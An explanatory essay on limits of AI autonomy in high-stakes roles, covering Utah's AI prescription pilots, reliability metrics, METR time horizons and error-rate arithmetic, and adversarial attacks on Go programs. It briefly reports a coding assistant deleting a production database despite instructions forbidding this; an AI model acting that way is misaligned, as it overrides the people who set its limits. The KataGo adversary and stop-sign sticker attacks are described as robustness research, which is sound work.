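# Brittleness, forgetting and the limits of AI autonomy in high-stakes roles

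## The argument and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) now plays a part in decisions about medicines, vehicles, computer networks and weapons. People disagree about how much of this decision-making they can safely hand over to it. One long-running argument is that they can hand over fairly little, because AI systems have faults that make them unfit to act alone where mistakes do serious harm. On this view, their performance collapses when conditions change, training on new material erases old skills, and they make reasoning errors that a competent person would notice. Opponents usually reply that larger and better-trained models will soon overcome these faults. The question is most pressing for the near term, meaning the one to three years from December 2026.

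### One prescription, decided three ways

Suppose a patient with high blood pressure has a prescription that has run out. An AI system could act as an adviser, checking the patient's record for drug interactions and side effects and passing a note to a doctor, who decides whether to renew the prescription. It could act under approval, doing the whole assessment and drafting a renewal that goes to the pharmacy only after a doctor signs it. Or it could act alone and send the renewal straight to the pharmacy.

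Utah has a plan for moving medical AI from needing a physician's approval to acting alone. The state has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, which treat chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, sets out three phases. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a physician reviews each renewal soon after it is issued. In phase three, doctors check only a random sample. In all three phases, the software may not handle controlled substances, start new prescriptions or change a treatment, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

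The officials were answering a letter in which eleven of the board's fourteen members had asked them to suspend the pilot. The board members feared that the software would come to authorize refills without proper clinical oversight. The officials refused, arguing that a physician was reviewing every refill. Both may be right, because the officials were defending phase one and the board members were objecting to phase three.

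Autonomy is the degree to which a system's decisions take effect without a person approving them first. It changes from phase to phase, though the software can stay the same. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. The central point Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each step. They rank agents by the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer, who can only watch. Their approver steps in only for risky cases that someone has specified in advance, so a Utah doctor who signs every renewal has more control than their approver does.

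*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea work. Three steps are enough for most purposes. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) assign 0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves, and 1 if the system decides. They also score how hard it is to override the system and how slowly its failures come to light, and take the highest of the three scores as the overall level. That rule seems too coarse for Utah, because phases two and three both score 1 even though a doctor who reviews every renewal within days can stop harm that a random sample would miss.

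A high-stakes role is one in which a single wrong decision can cause death, serious injury or large, hard-to-reverse loss. Renewing a drug without noticing a dangerous interaction is such a decision, but prescribing acne cream mostly is not. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began offering Utah patients acne prescriptions written by AI rather than a clinician. Doctors will review prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). For the next 400 patients, they will review prescriptions weekly, after the fact. After that, they will spot-check at least a tenth of prescriptions once a month. The company's chief executive defends the arrangement by pointing out that the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

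### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does those things, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow the distinction from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They split reliability into four parts: consistency from run to run, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited harm when the system fails.

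An average success rate is not enough to judge a system. Suppose two systems each succeed 90% of the time. The first always handles the same nine kinds of case correctly and always fails on the tenth. The second succeeds nine times out of ten on every kind of case, at random. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by taking the success rate p on each task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging over tasks. The first system scores 1, the maximum, and the second scores 0.64. A hospital that knows which kind of case the first system fails on can send those cases to a doctor and delegate the rest to the software. It cannot do this with the second system, whose failures are spread randomly over every kind of case.

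Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the more autonomous a system is, the more reliable it should be. If an agent gets nine tasks in ten right and nobody can tell beforehand which one it will get wrong, it can still help someone who reviews its work, but it should not work alone.

### Where the argument comes from

The familiar list of faults goes back to science writer Charles Q. Choi's article *7 Revealing Ways AIs Fail*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in September 2021. Soh's summary of the article lists brittleness, embedded bias, catastrophic forgetting, poor explainability, poor handling of uncertainty, lack of common sense, and bad mathematics. The case against autonomy draws mainly on brittleness, forgetting and the two faults that concern reasoning.

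Brittleness is a sharp drop in performance after a change in conditions that a competent person would handle easily. In Choi's example, image classifiers that recognized an upright school bus failed to recognize it 97% of the time, on average, when researchers turned it on its side, as it might lie after a crash.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills or knowledge when a neural network trains on something new. Shahroz Tariq and colleagues at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea trained a network to spot one kind of deepfake (a realistic fake image or video). Some months later they trained it on newer kinds, and it quickly lost the ability to detect the original kind.

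Mathematics used to be the clearest example of bad reasoning by AI. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at Berkeley trained a model on hundreds of thousands of worked problems, then tested it on 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. It got about 5% right. That result is out of date, since AI systems have overtaken people on advanced mathematics, but the complaint about reasoning persists. In her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell asks why such strong systems still sometimes fail at elementary-school problems, or answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another.

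Choi's article listed open engineering problems and described attempted remedies alongside the failures. Tariq's group, for instance, mixed a little of the old deepfake data into the new training. Mind Matters' *Sure, AI Could Run the World — Except for Its Fundamental Limits* drew a stronger conclusion from the list. It granted that the remedies for forgetting might well work but called the limitation fundamental anyway, because there is no one "in there" to do the remembering. This is a poor argument about safety, because if the remedy works, the detector catches the old deepfakes whether or not anyone is in there. Mind Matters also misreported a 97% failure rate as 97% of AIs failing.

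### Cummings on brittleness and maturity

Missy Cummings, then an engineering professor at Duke University, made the more serious version of the argument in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), which is mainly about computer vision. Vision algorithms of the time typically broke an image into edges, the transitions between light and dark, and learned which clusters of edges went with which label. Snow over part of a lane marking changes the edges, so the match fails. A human driver infers the rest of the line from the part that is visible.

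Cummings called that inference top-down reasoning, meaning perception guided by expectation. On this account, machine learning had only the bottom-up half, which builds a picture from sensor data. Cummings sorted driving tasks into four levels of increasing uncertainty. Keeping within a lane is a skill, and stopping at a stop sign is a rule. Recognizing a stop sign behind branches takes knowledge, and dealing with several contradictory signs takes expertise. Machines did well at the lowest level, but at higher levels they could fail at things that look trivial. In Las Vegas, a truck driver backed slowly toward a driverless shuttle, expecting it to give way as any driver would. The shuttle could not reverse, and the two collided.

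The usual response to such a failure is to collect more examples of it. Cummings thought this was a stopgap, because every new sensor or set of conditions would require more data.

The other half of the article concerns technological maturity, which NASA grades on nine readiness levels. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a *relevant* environment. At level 7, as Cummings reads the scale, the technology has worked in its final form in a *realistic* one. Driverless cars that gave impressive demonstrations in Arizona and California, but could not cope reliably with rain, snow or a low sun, were in Cummings's view at level 6. A system is only as mature as its least mature part. The Boeing 737 had flown for over fifty years when Boeing put new control software into the 737 MAX, and Cummings put that software at level 5 or 6. Cummings concludes that AI should not run safety-critical systems "without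 significant human oversight", but also warns against demanding perfection and sees a role for slow shuttles on protected routes.

The claim that machine learning cannot reason from context was about the technology of 2021, and newer systems could prove it wrong. The maturity test is as fair for a language model in 2026 as it was for a car in 2021, because it requires a system to perform under the conditions of actual use and does not depend on any theory of why systems fail.

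### The argument in numbered steps

Without its dated examples, the argument runs like this:

1. Present AI systems are brittle, they forget, and they sometimes reason or judge badly.
2. In high-stakes roles these faults cause more errors, or worse ones, than the role can bear.
3. People and technical safeguards will not catch enough of those errors before they do harm.
4. Developers will not remove the faults in the near term.
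5. Therefore, in the near term, only limited autonomy is safe in high-stakes roles.

Premise 2 needs the phrase "than the role can bear." Without it, the argument would also imply that doctors and drivers should never act alone, since they make mistakes too, and nobody accepts that conclusion. Establishing the premise requires an error rate and a standard to compare it with, so a list of AI failures is not enough.

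Premise 3, that errors will slip past the checks, is where autonomy enters. Srivastava and Sah write the expected loss from a decision as a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure and the level of automation) × average severity of the harm

Premises 1 and 2 concern the chance of failure, and the stakes of the role set the severity. Only the middle term depends on how much the system may do unsupervised. Srivastava and Sah assume that automation leaves the failure rate unchanged, though they admit that this can break down, for instance when an automated system handles more decisions and so meets more unusual cases. They illustrate the middle term with the trading firm Knight Capital. In August 2012 the firm deployed software in which a configuration error had reactivated old code, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The orders went out faster than people could stop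 them, and none of Choi's seven faults played any part.

Someone can therefore resist the conclusion without expecting AI to improve. Better checking, such as requiring a doctor to sign every renewal, would directly undermine premise 3. But requiring a signature makes the AI less autonomous, so this reply helps defenders of autonomous AI only if the checks work without a person approving each decision.

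### The scaling reply

The best-known reply to the argument is that scaling will remove the faults, which contradicts premise 4, the claim that they will last. Scaling means improving models with more computing power, data and training, including longer reasoning before an answer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this case in February 2026 in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei argues that clever special methods matter little compared with a few basic factors, which are computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working as everything else grows. Early language models trained on a narrow range of text generalized badly, and broad training fixed that. Amodei expects the same for models that learn by trial and reward, as their training spreads from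 mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

Amodei argues that enough varied examples teach a model to handle cases that nobody supplied. This responds directly to the problem of brittleness and to Cummings's complaint about fixing one gap at a time. On forgetting, Amodei saw a "good chance" that within a year or two developers would achieve continual learning, lasting improvement from experience after deployment without the loss of earlier abilities. Amodei also thought that most of AI's economic effect could arrive without continual learning, since a model can read what it needs for a job into its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once.

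This reply does not contradict premise 1 as a claim about the present, since Amodei said that AI's use of computers still "has to pass a point of reliability". He was also less certain about the timing than his tone suggested. He gave 90% odds of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, but described its arrival in one to three years as a hunch, more like 50/50. That milestone is much more ambitious than fixing the three faults, so his odds on the faults may well be higher. But premise 4 is only about the near term, so confidence about 2036 does not count against it.

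Amodei's prediction also falls short of what the reply needs. The scaling hypothesis is mostly about capability, but premise 2 depends on reliability, and Rabanser and colleagues hold that more capability does not automatically bring more reliability. Whether reliability has in practice improved with capability needs to be measured.

### Two meanings of "limit"

People who say that these faults "limit" AI autonomy may mean a safety limit, a degree of autonomy beyond which the expected harm is too great for the role. Or they may mean an adoption limit, the most autonomy that hospitals, companies and governments will in fact grant AI. The numbered argument is about safety, but much of the evidence people offer for it is about adoption.

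Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. In a later essay from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they list some of the "speed limits" between a new capability and its economic impact: firms have to build products, reorganize work and deal with regulation. These steps would slow down even a flawless system. Amodei, who expects far faster progress, also says that adoption takes time, because a large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve new software.

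People's preferences also hold back adoption, and only some of them concern errors. *You Shall Not Pass!*, a 2026 survey of software developers, asked how much they would let AI do on its own in their work. The median response was that AI output should take effect only after the developer's explicit approval, and 26% would let AI proceed without it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), adults who considered 45 everyday and work scenarios also tended to want AI to do much of a task while a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Those who worried about losing personal fulfillment wanted less automation, and making AI more accurate will not resolve that worry.

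Adoption can also run ahead of safety. Rabanser and colleagues cite the software company Replit's coding assistant, which had been given access to a production database and deleted it despite instructions forbidding this. Anthropic's objection that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons is a claim about the safety limit, which an army could accept or ignore. Utah approved Nolla's acne prescriptions while John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, doubted that AI tools could meet the standard for practicing medicine on their own. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that Doctronic's agreement allowed AI to act alone, but that the company still had doctors in the loop in mid-2026.

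## How error rates limit what can be delegated

Whether a role can be safely delegated to an AI system depends partly on how often the system gets the job wrong. People tend to underestimate that rate because they judge the system on single tasks, while most jobs worth delegating involve many steps in a row.

### How small errors add up

If an agent must complete 100 independent steps and any failed step ruins the job, a 99% success rate per step gives it a 37% chance of finishing (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. Finishing 99% of such jobs would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps.

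The same arithmetic applies to a system that makes many short decisions. Software that renews prescriptions correctly 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 renewals without a mistake. But one bad renewal does not affect the other 999, so in that role the useful figure is the expected number of errors, which is one.

The 37% figure for the agent depends on two assumptions, both of which are often false. One is that errors at different steps are independent. They may instead cluster in the jobs that the agent misunderstands. If the agent fails at every step in 1% of jobs and makes no errors in the rest, its success rate per step is still 99%, but 99% of jobs succeed instead of 37%.

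The other assumption is that the agent never recovers from an error. A programmer who writes a faulty line usually sees a test fail and fixes the line. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it finishes 90% of its 100-step jobs. An agent can repair an error only if the step can be undone. If it deletes the only copy of a file, it may notice at once and still be unable to restore it.

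### METR's time horizon

For real work, nobody knows how many steps a task contains or how often an agent fails at each. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. The formula that METR (2026) gives in a review of its modelling assumptions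 can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate: h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is one ninety-ninth of it.

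A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The estimates are also very rough. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Part of the uncertainty arises because METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that capabilities are getting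 harder to measure.

A more serious problem for high-stakes roles is the kind of task that METR can use. Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. Software must be able to score every task, no task involves other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and very few are "punishing", whereas high-stakes roles are punishing by definition.

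Success rates on real work are lower than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents succeeded at tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. In October 2026, they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to estimate the length of task that agents can complete with 80% success. This 80% horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times shorter than the essay extrapolates from METR's benchmark. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools.

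METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A hospital therefore cannot use a time horizon measured on self-contained programming tasks to decide how long a job it can delegate to an AI.

### From 50% to 99%

Few people would hand a high-stakes job to a system that fails half the time, so they need the time horizon at a success rate of 99% or higher. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone who wants one has to extrapolate from the middle of the success curve, and the estimate depends heavily on which type of curve they fit.

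Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. Ord supposed that this rate is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. More generally, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability divides it by ten.

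Ord argued for this curve because it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve while using one parameter instead of two. It also has a natural explanation, which is that errors compound over many subtasks without much recovery. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the curve implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15. The curve fitted people less well. They succeeded at about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would leave them at 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%.

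Ord has since given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord credits Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, to the same data:

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 × (t/T50)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, with values clustering around 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37. Each time the distance into the task doubles, the hazard drops by about a quarter if k is 0.6 and by about a third if k is 0.37.

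The table gives the longest task that a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could complete at each success rate. It covers the two hazard models and the type of curve METR uses, a log-logistic with β set to 1.

| Success rate needed | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min | 4 h |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 42 min | 1 h 47 min |
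| 99% | 14 min | 50 s | 10 min |
| 99.9% | 83 s | 1 s | 58 s |

A falling hazard raises the success rate on long tasks but lowers it on short ones. On a 64-hour task, this agent would succeed 20% of the time under the Weibull, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. All three curves pass through the same 50% point, so a hazard that ends lower has to start higher. For someone who needs 99% reliability, the falling hazard cuts the longest task that can be delegated from a quarter of an hour to less than a minute.

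Ord warns that the Weibull makes the 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic does, and that the data do not show which curve is right. (In the table the ratio is closer to one-twelfth, because it depends on the slopes.) The log-logistic fits slightly better, but Ord slightly favors the Weibull as the more plausible account of how tasks fail. Even if the right curve were known, the 99% horizon would still depend on its slope. METR's estimates for Opus 4.6, 12 hours at 50% and roughly 70 minutes at 80%, imply a β of about 0.6 instead of 1. With that slope, the log-logistic gives the imaginary agent a 99% horizon of 27 seconds, which is shorter than the Weibull's.

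The easiest tasks cause much of this instability. Models occasionally fail easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower everywhere. To test the effect, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

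Error rates may also have a floor, however short the task. METR tried capping its success curve at 99.5%, inspired by research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. An agent with an error floor above 1% cannot reach 99% success at any task length, so it has no 99% horizon.

Shorter tasks are not always easier for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a steady relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. If that holds for other work, cutting a half-hour assignment into two-minute pieces would do little to make each piece safer. The 14-minute figure in the table falls within this range.

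The imaginary agent's 99% horizon could be a quarter of an hour or a few seconds, or it might not exist. An organization that needs 99% reliability has to measure the horizon on the specific job.

### Failures that repeat and failures that vary

OpenAI's figures from real work are also evidence against a constant hazard. The success rate was 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Under a constant hazard, roughly doubling the task length would square the success rate, lowering it to about 21%.

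Agents may appear less likely to fail as they go because tasks differ in difficulty, as Ord suggests in a footnote to a 2025 paper, rather than because agents settle into a task. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting through each hour without failing on half of all tasks, and a 50% chance on the other half. In the first hour, it fails on about 25% of the tasks. Most of the remaining tasks are easy ones, so in the second hour it fails on only 17% of them. The overall hourly failure rate falls even though the rate on each task stays the same.

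METR has evidence that a model's reliability varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest. Its average near 50% therefore mostly reflected consistent differences between tasks rather than randomness between attempts.

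Retrying works only against random failure. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the third of tasks where its results vary. One attempt at each task then gives an overall success rate of 50%. With five attempts at each task and a perfect way of recognizing a correct answer, it would solve nearly all of that third, but its overall success rate would rise only to 66%. If every failure had been random, five attempts would have raised it to 97%. A second copy of the same model, asked to check the first, may fail on the same tasks.

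Retrying also requires that failed attempts do no harm. Software engineers can try five versions of a program in a test environment and keep the one that works. Doctors can't test prescriptions on a patient this way, because a wrong one can harm the patient.

A hospital can send a doctor the cases that a system always gets wrong only if the hospital can recognize those cases beforehand. This is hard. METR found that the tasks GPT-5 always solved took people about as long as those it never solved, so nobody could have used task length to tell them apart. An organization that cannot sort its cases has to treat the average error rate as the risk of every case.

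### When acting alone pays

How low must the error rate be? For a first answer, compare the cost of letting a system act alone with the cost of having someone review each decision. Write e₁ for the error rate when the system acts alone, e₂ for the rate that remains after review, c for the cost of one review and L for the cost of one error. Acting alone costs e₁ × L per decision, on average. Reviewing costs c + e₂ × L. Acting alone is therefore cheaper only if

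e₁ − e₂ < c / L

The left side is the extra error rate that comes from dropping the review.

Suppose that a doctor's check of a renewed prescription costs $20 and a typical error leads to $2,000 of additional treatment. The software may then act alone if skipping the check adds less than one error per 100 renewals (20/2,000, or 1%). If an error instead causes a lasting injury that costs $2 million, the threshold is one added error per 100,000 renewals, which is a thousand times lower even though the software and the doctor are the same.

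Suppose a reviewer would catch every error made by the imaginary agent with the 16-hour horizon. At a threshold of 1%, the agent could act alone on jobs that take a person up to 14 minutes under the constant-hazard model, or 50 seconds under the Weibull model. At one in 100,000, even under the constant-hazard model, it could act alone only on jobs that take a person less than a second, and hardly any jobs are that short.

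That calculation is too strict in one respect, because it assumes that every failure causes the $2 million injury. In many failed tasks, the agent simply stops or produces output that obviously doesn't work. If only one failure in a hundred causes the injury and the rest cost almost nothing, the average failure costs about $20,000 and the threshold rises to one in 1,000. Making failures less harmful can therefore justify as much autonomy as making them less frequent.

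The burden of review, c, includes any harm caused by waiting for it. A car's automatic emergency brake can cause a crash by braking for no reason, so L is high, but asking the driver for approval would use up the seconds in which braking could help. Because this delay makes c so large, acting alone can be the better choice even at an error rate that nobody would accept for prescriptions. Defenders of automatic renewals can make a milder form of this argument, since a patient who waits a week for a signature may go without medicine during that time.

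The rule is easy to misuse when reviewers miss many errors. A reviewer who catches half of all errors removes only half of the risk, so where the threshold would otherwise be 1%, the software could err on 2% of renewals and still pass. The threshold rises because the review is less valuable, even though the software is no safer. The rule also compares only two ways of using the system, with and without review, and both may be worse than leaving the job to a person. A company that reviews badly should not be able to cite its poor results as a reason to stop reviewing.

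### Why safety rules cap the probability

Safety regulators often set a maximum probability of serious failure, whatever a check would cost, instead of calculating c/L. Under aviation guidelines, for example, a fault that could destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

The break-even error rate, c/L, is the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. Calculating it requires a price for that loss, and people disagree about the price of a death. The savings and the losses also go to different people. Suppose a company issues 10 million renewals a year without review, at the break-even error rate for a $2 million injury. The company saves $200 million on reviews, while 100 patients suffer injuries worth $200 million in total. Compensation could in principle correct this imbalance, if the patients can prove what went wrong and the company can pay.

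Expected cost is also the same for one large loss as for many small ones with the same total. A company that could absorb a thousand losses of $400,000 over a decade could be destroyed by a single loss of $400 million. Using copies of one AI model makes the single large loss more likely, because every copy has the same systematic faults.

If regulators set a cap without considering the alternative, it can keep out a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people now doing the job. The c/L comparison has the same problem if it leaves those people out. The remedy in both cases is to compare the system with what would happen without it, which may mean relying on a tired doctor or having no doctor at all.

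### Damage that grows until someone notices

So far L has been a fixed amount, but the cost of an error often depends on how soon someone finds it. A simple way to write this is

L = u + g × D

where u is the damage done immediately and beyond repair, g is the further damage per day, and D is the number of days until someone notices and stops it. Suppose that a wrong dose does $500 of harm at once and $50 more for each day the patient keeps taking it. If the error goes unnoticed for 30 days, it costs $2,000, and with a $20 review the threshold for acting alone is 1%. If a follow-up message brings it to light after one day, it costs $550, and the threshold rises to 3.6%. The software could make more than three times as many mistakes without changing the answer.

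Reversibility therefore matters as much as the error rate. For acne cream that causes redness, u is small and a patient can stop using the cream, so checking after the fact prevents much of the harm. But under Nolla's monthly spot checks, a new fault that patients do not report could persist for a month or longer. For a drug combination that can stop the heart, u is nearly the whole loss, so only a check before the drugs reach the patient can help.

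Fast systems need a unit of time shorter than a day. Knight Capital's trading software lost almost $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. At that pace, an automatic cutoff after the first minute would have prevented about 98% of the loss, even if the software were no more accurate.

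## Brittleness when conditions change

A system's error rate on past cases predicts its future errors only while new cases resemble the old ones. When they no longer do, a brittle system can go from making very few mistakes to making a great many.

### How a shortcut forms

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its average error on a set of training examples. In symbols, training looks for the model f that minimizes

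average over training cases of Loss(f(x), y)

where x is the input, y is the right answer, and the loss grows as the model's output gets further from y. Any feature of x that helps to predict y lowers this average, whether or not it has anything to do with why y is right. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general.

A hospital might train a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its sickest patients cannot walk to the X-ray room, so staff X-ray them at the bedside with a portable machine that leaves a small mark in the corner of each image. If 90% of the images with the mark show pneumonia and 90% of those without it do not, a network that looks only at the mark will be right 90% of the time. The mark is much easier to learn than the faint shadows of pneumonia, so the network may rely on it and learn little about lungs.

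Testing the network on more of the hospital's own images will not reveal the shortcut, because the mark predicts pneumonia in those images too. But when a clinic that uses portable machines for everyone buys the software, the network diagnoses pneumonia in every patient. If 10% of the clinic's patients have the disease, accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, although the software has not changed.

Researchers call the difference between the two sets of patients a distribution shift, meaning that the mix of cases in use differs from the mix in training. Adding images from a hundred different hospitals would probably fix the problem, but adding more from the first hospital would not, because the mark would predict pneumonia just as well in those. This is why people who expect scaling to cure brittleness emphasize the breadth of training data so strongly.

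### Four kinds of change

Some changes happen without anyone intending them, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or snow covers a road. Cummings gives the example of speech software that recognizes a sentence spoken by someone from New York City but not the same sentence spoken by someone from Appalachia. Such a change can affect a large share of cases at once, and it may be permanent.

Even when the overall mix of cases stays the same, a rare event can be unlike almost anything in the training data. For example, image classifiers failed to recognize a school bus lying on its side.

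Rewording a problem doesn't change the facts or the right answer. A competent person would barely notice the difference, so a drop in performance after rewording is especially good evidence that the system relies on a shortcut.

Attackers deliberately look for inputs that make a system fail. Cummings cites researchers who made a vision algorithm read a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign by putting four stickers on it. An organization can work out an average error rate from how often snow falls or buses tip over, but it cannot do this for attacks because the attacker chooses how often the bad input appears.

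### Superhuman Go programs and their weak opponents

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. It should be a favorable setting for robust AI because the best programs are far stronger than any person and an opponent can only place a stone or pass.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing enormous numbers of games against itself. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

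The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. They then gave KataGo a rule against passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So they trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. With 4,096 steps of search per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97% of its games to the new adversary. With 10 million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

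Amateurs beat the adversary at Go, because it has learned only how to exploit KataGo and similar programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games, used the same strategy without a computer's help, and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggest that self-play is a likely cause. A program trained only against itself may learn a kind of shortcut for judging whether stones are safe, which works in its own games but fails badly on rings.

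Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small share of practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training an adversary to beat KataGo and then training KataGo to beat the adversary. For the third, they built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's network type caused the weakness. They then trained a new adversary against each defended program, which searched 65,536 steps per move.

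| Defense | Games lost to a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring-attack positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

All three adversaries used variations on the ring attack. These variations look minor to people and are no harder for them to defend against. The researchers also found an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. An adversary using it beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at a lower search setting.

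The defenses did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Defending against a known attack also takes relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

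These results may not apply as strongly outside Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and their adversary had a fixed opponent and as many practice games as it needed. Anyone can practice like this against a model they can download, but not against a hospital's system that they can reach only a few times a day. An attacker with such limited access could gain a little by practicing on a different program. The ring adversary trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program.

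### Medical questions without the familiar answer

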